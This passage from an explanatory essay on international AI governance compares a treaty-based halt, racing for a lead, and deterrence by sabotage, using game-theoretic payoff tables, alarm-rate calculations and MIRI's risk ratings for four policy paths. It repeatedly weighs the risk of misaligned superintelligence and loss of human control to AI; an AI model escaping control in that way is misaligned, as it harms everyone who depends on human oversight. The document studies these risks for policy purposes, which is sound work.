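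Barnett notes that countries expecting a ban may hide chips before it starts, and that few would willingly let inspectors into military data centres. Governments can reduce both problems by tracking chips now, before they agree on limits. Chips that have already spread are hard to find, but Barnett considers it almost impossible to reverse algorithmic progress or the release of a dangerous model.

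### Power and lost benefits

Scher and colleagues admit that a government could misuse a system that tracks chips and monitors researchers, but they argue that having no agreement would be worse, because perhaps one to ten people would then control the first superintelligence. Limiting inspectors' authority and sharing it between countries would reduce the danger but not remove it. *AI 2040* relies more on openness and having many companies at the same level, with each country regulating its own. That protects better against a single dominant company or government, but it puts very capable systems in more hands.

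People would lose far fewer of AI's benefits under *AI 2040* than under MIRI's treaty. In *AI 2040*, the American economy is growing by about 85% a year by 2033, and only 8% of Americans have paid jobs by 2037. If this is roughly right, a person waiting for a cancer treatment might wait a few years longer under *AI 2040* than in an unrestricted race that went well. Under MIRI's treaty, she could still benefit from existing models and narrow medical AI, but she might wait decades for everything else.

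A long delay also leaves people exposed to nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers that aligned AI might reduce. Carlsmith's test is whether another year's delay reduces the risk from misalignment enough to be worthwhile. The first few years of either plan could still pass this test, but the thirtieth year of a halt would pass only if alignment was still unsolved and people were still making progress on it.

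### Where politics stood in late 2026

The AI Futures Project gives *AI 2040* or something like it a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that fear of a common danger would not settle who keeps the lead. *AI 2040* offers China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. China would see an agreement that preserved a decisive American advantage as a way of holding it back. Better inspections cannot resolve this disagreement, though both governments might accept an uncomfortable bargain if they feared the alternative enough.

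The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November 2026, fell far short of either proposal. Its signatories were six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Neither proposal could work without the American and Chinese governments, although an agreement can begin without Meta.

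Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026) that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 is a more promising place to start than the Paris Call because both the United States and China belong to it. But the compact, as described, would not limit AI's capability or the pace of its development.

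A staged version of MIRI's treaty begins with transparency and measures to build confidence, so the Paris Call and the compact could be early steps towards it, but they would have to lead to inspections quickly. Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wants countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, by November 2027. If OpenAI's loss keeps falling at its 2026 rate, it will fall as much in that year as it would have in seven years at the earlier rate.

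## Relying on a lead or on threats between rivals

If no agreement holds, a government can try to stay ahead of its rivals or threaten to stop them. Neither strategy needs a treaty, so both are easier to begin than a negotiated slowdown.

### How a lead of months could become decisive

People who favour racing usually expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) traces this expectation to automated AI research. Once AI systems do the research, whoever has the best systems can improve them fastest, so a small lead might grow until nobody can catch up. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

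At the recent pace of progress, a company six months ahead has about three times its rival's effective compute. If both companies go through an intelligence explosion that fits ten years of progress into one, and the leader starts six months earlier, it will have made five years' worth of progress by the time its rival starts. That is a 100,000-fold gain in effective compute. The two companies' systems would then differ almost as much as GPT-2 and o3, even though the lead is still six months.

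If the leader's progress levels off when the explosion ends, the rival closes this gap six months later. To make its advantage permanent, the leader would have to disable the rival's project or build overwhelming weapons within those six months.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that a leader could get far enough ahead to dominate a rival. A slightly better system may never be enough, especially against a rival with nuclear weapons. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons, which factories take time to build.

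The rival could also steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of computer security whose top level can withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. AI companies generally reach level two or three, and a few months of quick fixes are very unlikely to get them to level four. A successful theft would close most of a five-year gap at once if the thief had the chips and skill to use the model, but the stolen model would keep any misalignment it had.

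### What a lead is worth

A careful leader would use its lead to work on safety, as in Greenblatt's Plans B and C, but each month it uses this way shrinks its lead. If it stops to study its systems until the rival catches up, it no longer has a lead to protect it.

Racing for the lead also leaves less time for safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI and use it for alignment research before the next one arrives. More powerful systems may make this research more productive, but researchers still need time to work with them. Tests that reveal danger are also much less useful to a company that can't risk stopping.

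Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing harder raises a country's chance of building superintelligence first from 50% to 80%, but also raises the chance that the winning system is misaligned from 20% to 50%. The country's chance of winning with an aligned system stays at 40% (0.5 × 0.8 before, 0.8 × 0.5 after). Its rival's chance of doing so falls from 40% to 10%, and the chance of disaster rises by the same 30 percentage points.

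Amadori and colleagues find that people who expect one country to dominate and people who expect human extinction largely agree about how fast AI will advance, but disagree about whether anyone could control the resulting AI. A government that races for dominance is therefore betting that its AI will be aligned, even if it sees the race as purely military.

### Two countries in a race

In this invented example, two countries each value winning at 1, losing at 0.2, a joint slowdown at 0.7 and disaster at 0. Any AI built by racing has probability m of being misaligned, and a misaligned AI means disaster for both. A country that races alone always wins, and if both race, each wins half the time. The table shows one country's expected value.

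| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow down** | 0.7 | 0.2 × (1 − m) |
| **Race** | 1 − m | 0.6 × (1 − m) |

If its rival races, a country does better by racing too at any m below 1. If the rival slows down, racing yields 1 − m, which is more than the 0.7 from a joint slowdown only if m is below 0.3. When m is below 0.3, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race although each would do better if both slowed down.

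Above 0.3, both slowing down and both racing are stable, as in Carlsmith's stag hunt. The result then depends on trust. Slowing down is better if the chance that the rival will do the same is above

0.4 × (1 − m) / (0.1 + 0.6m)

| Chance of misalignment (m) | Trust needed to slow down |
|---|---|
| 40% | 71% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 23% |
| 90% | 6% |

The governments' choices depend on how likely they believe misalignment is. Suppose the true chance is 50%, but both governments believe it is 20%. Each expects 0.8 from breaking a slowdown, so they race, and each gets 0.3 on average instead of 0.7.

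One overconfident government is enough to cause a race. It will race whatever its rival does, and a rival that knows this does better by racing too, even if the rival's own estimate of the risk is correct. Two governments that both put the risk at 50% may also race if each thinks the other puts it at 20%. Evidence of misalignment is therefore most useful when both governments see it and each knows that the other has seen it.

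Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar division with a more general model. They work at RAND, an American research organisation. In their model, racing is the best choice whatever the rival does if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

where A is the value of being first, B the value of being second, and c the cost to both countries of the extra danger. The remaining term, x, is the chance that a careful country still finishes first against one that races. If extra speed hardly changes who wins, x is close to 0.5 and there is little reason to race.

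They also consider a race with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any of them. Each country can threaten to race permanently if the other cheats. This threat can sustain cooperation if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and careful development benefits the countries more than racing in the meantime. As AGI gets closer, the countries have less future cooperation to lose, so an informal truce might collapse just as an intelligence explosion began. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) is more pessimistic. In its models, repeated rounds make the competition worse, though adding shared dangers such as misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

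Beliefs also mattered in RAND exercises that asked participants to advise the US government on the arrival of AGI. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that participants who expected a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures.

### Deterrence by sabotage

The threat of sabotage could make racing less attractive even to a government that does not fear misalignment. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a system in which any state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack, this system relies on rivals stopping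 a project before it succeeds.

A state might escalate its response in steps, from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally threats against things that have nothing to do with AI. Starting with the milder steps gives the other side a chance to back down. Hendrycks suggests that one trigger for such responses could be thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research.

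In the two-country example, suppose both governments think m is only 10%, so the payoff from cheating on a slowdown is 0.9. If sabotage stops a cheating country with probability s and leaves it with 0.6, the expected payoff from cheating falls to 0.9 − 0.3s. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once s is above about 67%.

This depends on a failed attempt being worse than never trying. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a country loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or a rival stops it. If so, a country in the example that cheated and was sabotaged would still get 0.7, and it would do better by cheating unless sabotage was certain to succeed.

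Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a country determined to race would also have to pay for protection against attack, leaving less for research. If it kept going, its rivals could escalate further. These consequences do make a failed attempt worse than restraint, but the most severe come from the steps most likely to start a war.

### Seeing an attempt in time

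The threat of sabotage works only if rivals can notice that a country is racing ahead, decide what to do and stop it before it gains a decisive advantage. If this takes five months during an explosion that fits ten years of progress into one, the racing country would make about four years' worth of progress before the sabotage took effect.

One critic, David Abecassis, argues that an explosion could be over in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections it takes months or years. The growth estimates make their answer more likely to be right, but months may still not be enough time, because even an ideal observer might not recognise an acceleration until near its end.

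Rivals also have to agree on what counts as an attempt. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) warns that a country could approach fully automated research in steps too small to justify an attack. During 2026, for example, AI systems did a growing share of Anthropic's research, but there was no obvious time to strike.

Hendrycks and Khoja think a vague limit can still deter rivals. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be. However, a rival might never notice that a laboratory had stopped relying on its human researchers, whereas everyone would notice a cyberattack that took down the power grid.

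Satellites and sales records can reveal data centres and chips, but not a better algorithm. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which surprised senior American policymakers partly because its developers had needed much less computing infrastructure than American companies. Monitoring could also cause false alarms, because a country that stockpiles chips for an ordinary cloud computing service might look as if it were preparing for superintelligence.

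False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival makes a real attempt in 2% of three-month periods. An intelligence service detects 90% of real attempts but also raises a false alarm in 5% of the other periods. When it raises an alarm, the chance that the attempt is real is

(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) = about 27%

Nearly three in four alarms would be false, which is a good reason to start with mild responses. But a government that fears a fast intelligence explosion may feel it has no time for them, and its rival, knowing this, has a reason to attack first.

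Inspections would reduce these errors. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Because most laboratories have poor security, Hendrycks and Khoja would begin with espionage and add inspections over time.

Deterring rivals by threatening sabotage depends partly on poor security. Barnett and Scher point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that AI projects would need enough security to keep their models away from terrorists, but not so much that rival governments could no longer watch and sabotage them. A country that relies on a lead needs the best security it can get, but if it protects its laboratories, its rivals may conclude that it is preparing to race.

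### Whether sabotage would stop a project

MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a determined government. If an attacker damages a training run, the developer can restart from a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed equipment in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games that MIRI cites, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both countries without stopping them.

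Hendrycks and Khoja are more optimistic because frontier AI needs enormous data centres, which are hard to put underground, and because the supply chain for the best chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. They may be right that enough force could stop a project, but missile strikes on data centres are much harder to keep limited than computer worms, and a government may hesitate to order them on uncertain evidence.

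MIRI proposes setting the limits earlier, on advanced chip factories or large concentrations of chips. Rivals could see a violation more easily and would have longer to respond, but people would have to wait longer for some of AI's benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja also want deterrence to lead to international verification within years. Both proposals would therefore end up needing much of the monitoring that a negotiated slowdown requires.

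Even a delay could help people survive if researchers used it for alignment, but a country under attack might instead spend the time hiding its projects. Barnett and Scher add that the threats are mainly a response to the danger of domination. Two countries that no longer feared each other could still rush to build misaligned systems for economic reasons.

### Four paths for governments

Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, compare deterrence with three other paths. In the first, countries build an "off switch", the ability to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and eventually use it to halt that development. In a US national project, the American government races to build superintelligence and control AI worldwide. Under a light-touch approach, it leaves private companies mostly alone. These are their ratings of the risks:

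| Path | Loss of control to AI | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Lock-in means that harmful conditions become permanent, for example under a stable worldwide dictatorship. A halt carries some of this risk because somebody has to control the world's AI chips.

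A national project could keep dangerous models away from terrorists, but it could fail in at least seven ways. The United States might lose its lead, let dangerous capabilities spread, or provoke a war, or its chips or methods might not be good enough to build superintelligence. If it did build superintelligence, the system might be misaligned or fail to overcome other countries' nuclear deterrents, or someone might use it to seize power. Avoiding one failure can make others more likely. For example, moving faster protects the lead but leaves less time for alignment and gives rivals more reason to attack.

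Under the light-touch approach, companies race each other, foreign governments can steal their models, and powerful open models may reach terrorists. Its supporters hope defensive technology will keep up with these threats. Barnett and Scher doubt it can, especially against biological weapons, and expect governments to take more control as AI becomes important to national security.

The threat of sabotage gets a better rating than racing on loss of control, because it could slow development, but its risk of war is still rated high. The ratings are judgements by two people who favour a halt, and they describe each path once a country is on it, not how likely a halt is to happen or to last. Someone who thinks a halt has almost no chance could accept every rating in the table and still prefer deterrence.

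Better security for models and better knowledge of other countries' capabilities would help with either a national project or a halt. A government that had brought its AI companies into one project would also have fewer developers to stop if it later decided on a halt.

### Making second place less frightening

Governments could also try to make losing the race less terrible. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or restrict AI progress. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances, as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

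In the two-country example, suppose that better defences raise the value of losing from 0.2 to 0.5 and lower the value of winning from 1 to 0.8, because the winner can no longer dominate the loser. Breaking a slowdown is then tempting only if m is below 12.5%, instead of 30%. If m is 50%, slowing down is worthwhile for each country if there is at least a 20% chance that its rival will too, instead of 50%.

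RAND suggests that in plausible intermediate scenarios, a country that loses the race to advanced AI could later pull ahead if it is even modestly better at managing risks and recovering from damage. That gives countries a reason to race less desperately, provided the winner's system is aligned or people can still contain it. Against a misaligned superintelligence, the country in second place would need the same defences as the country that built it.
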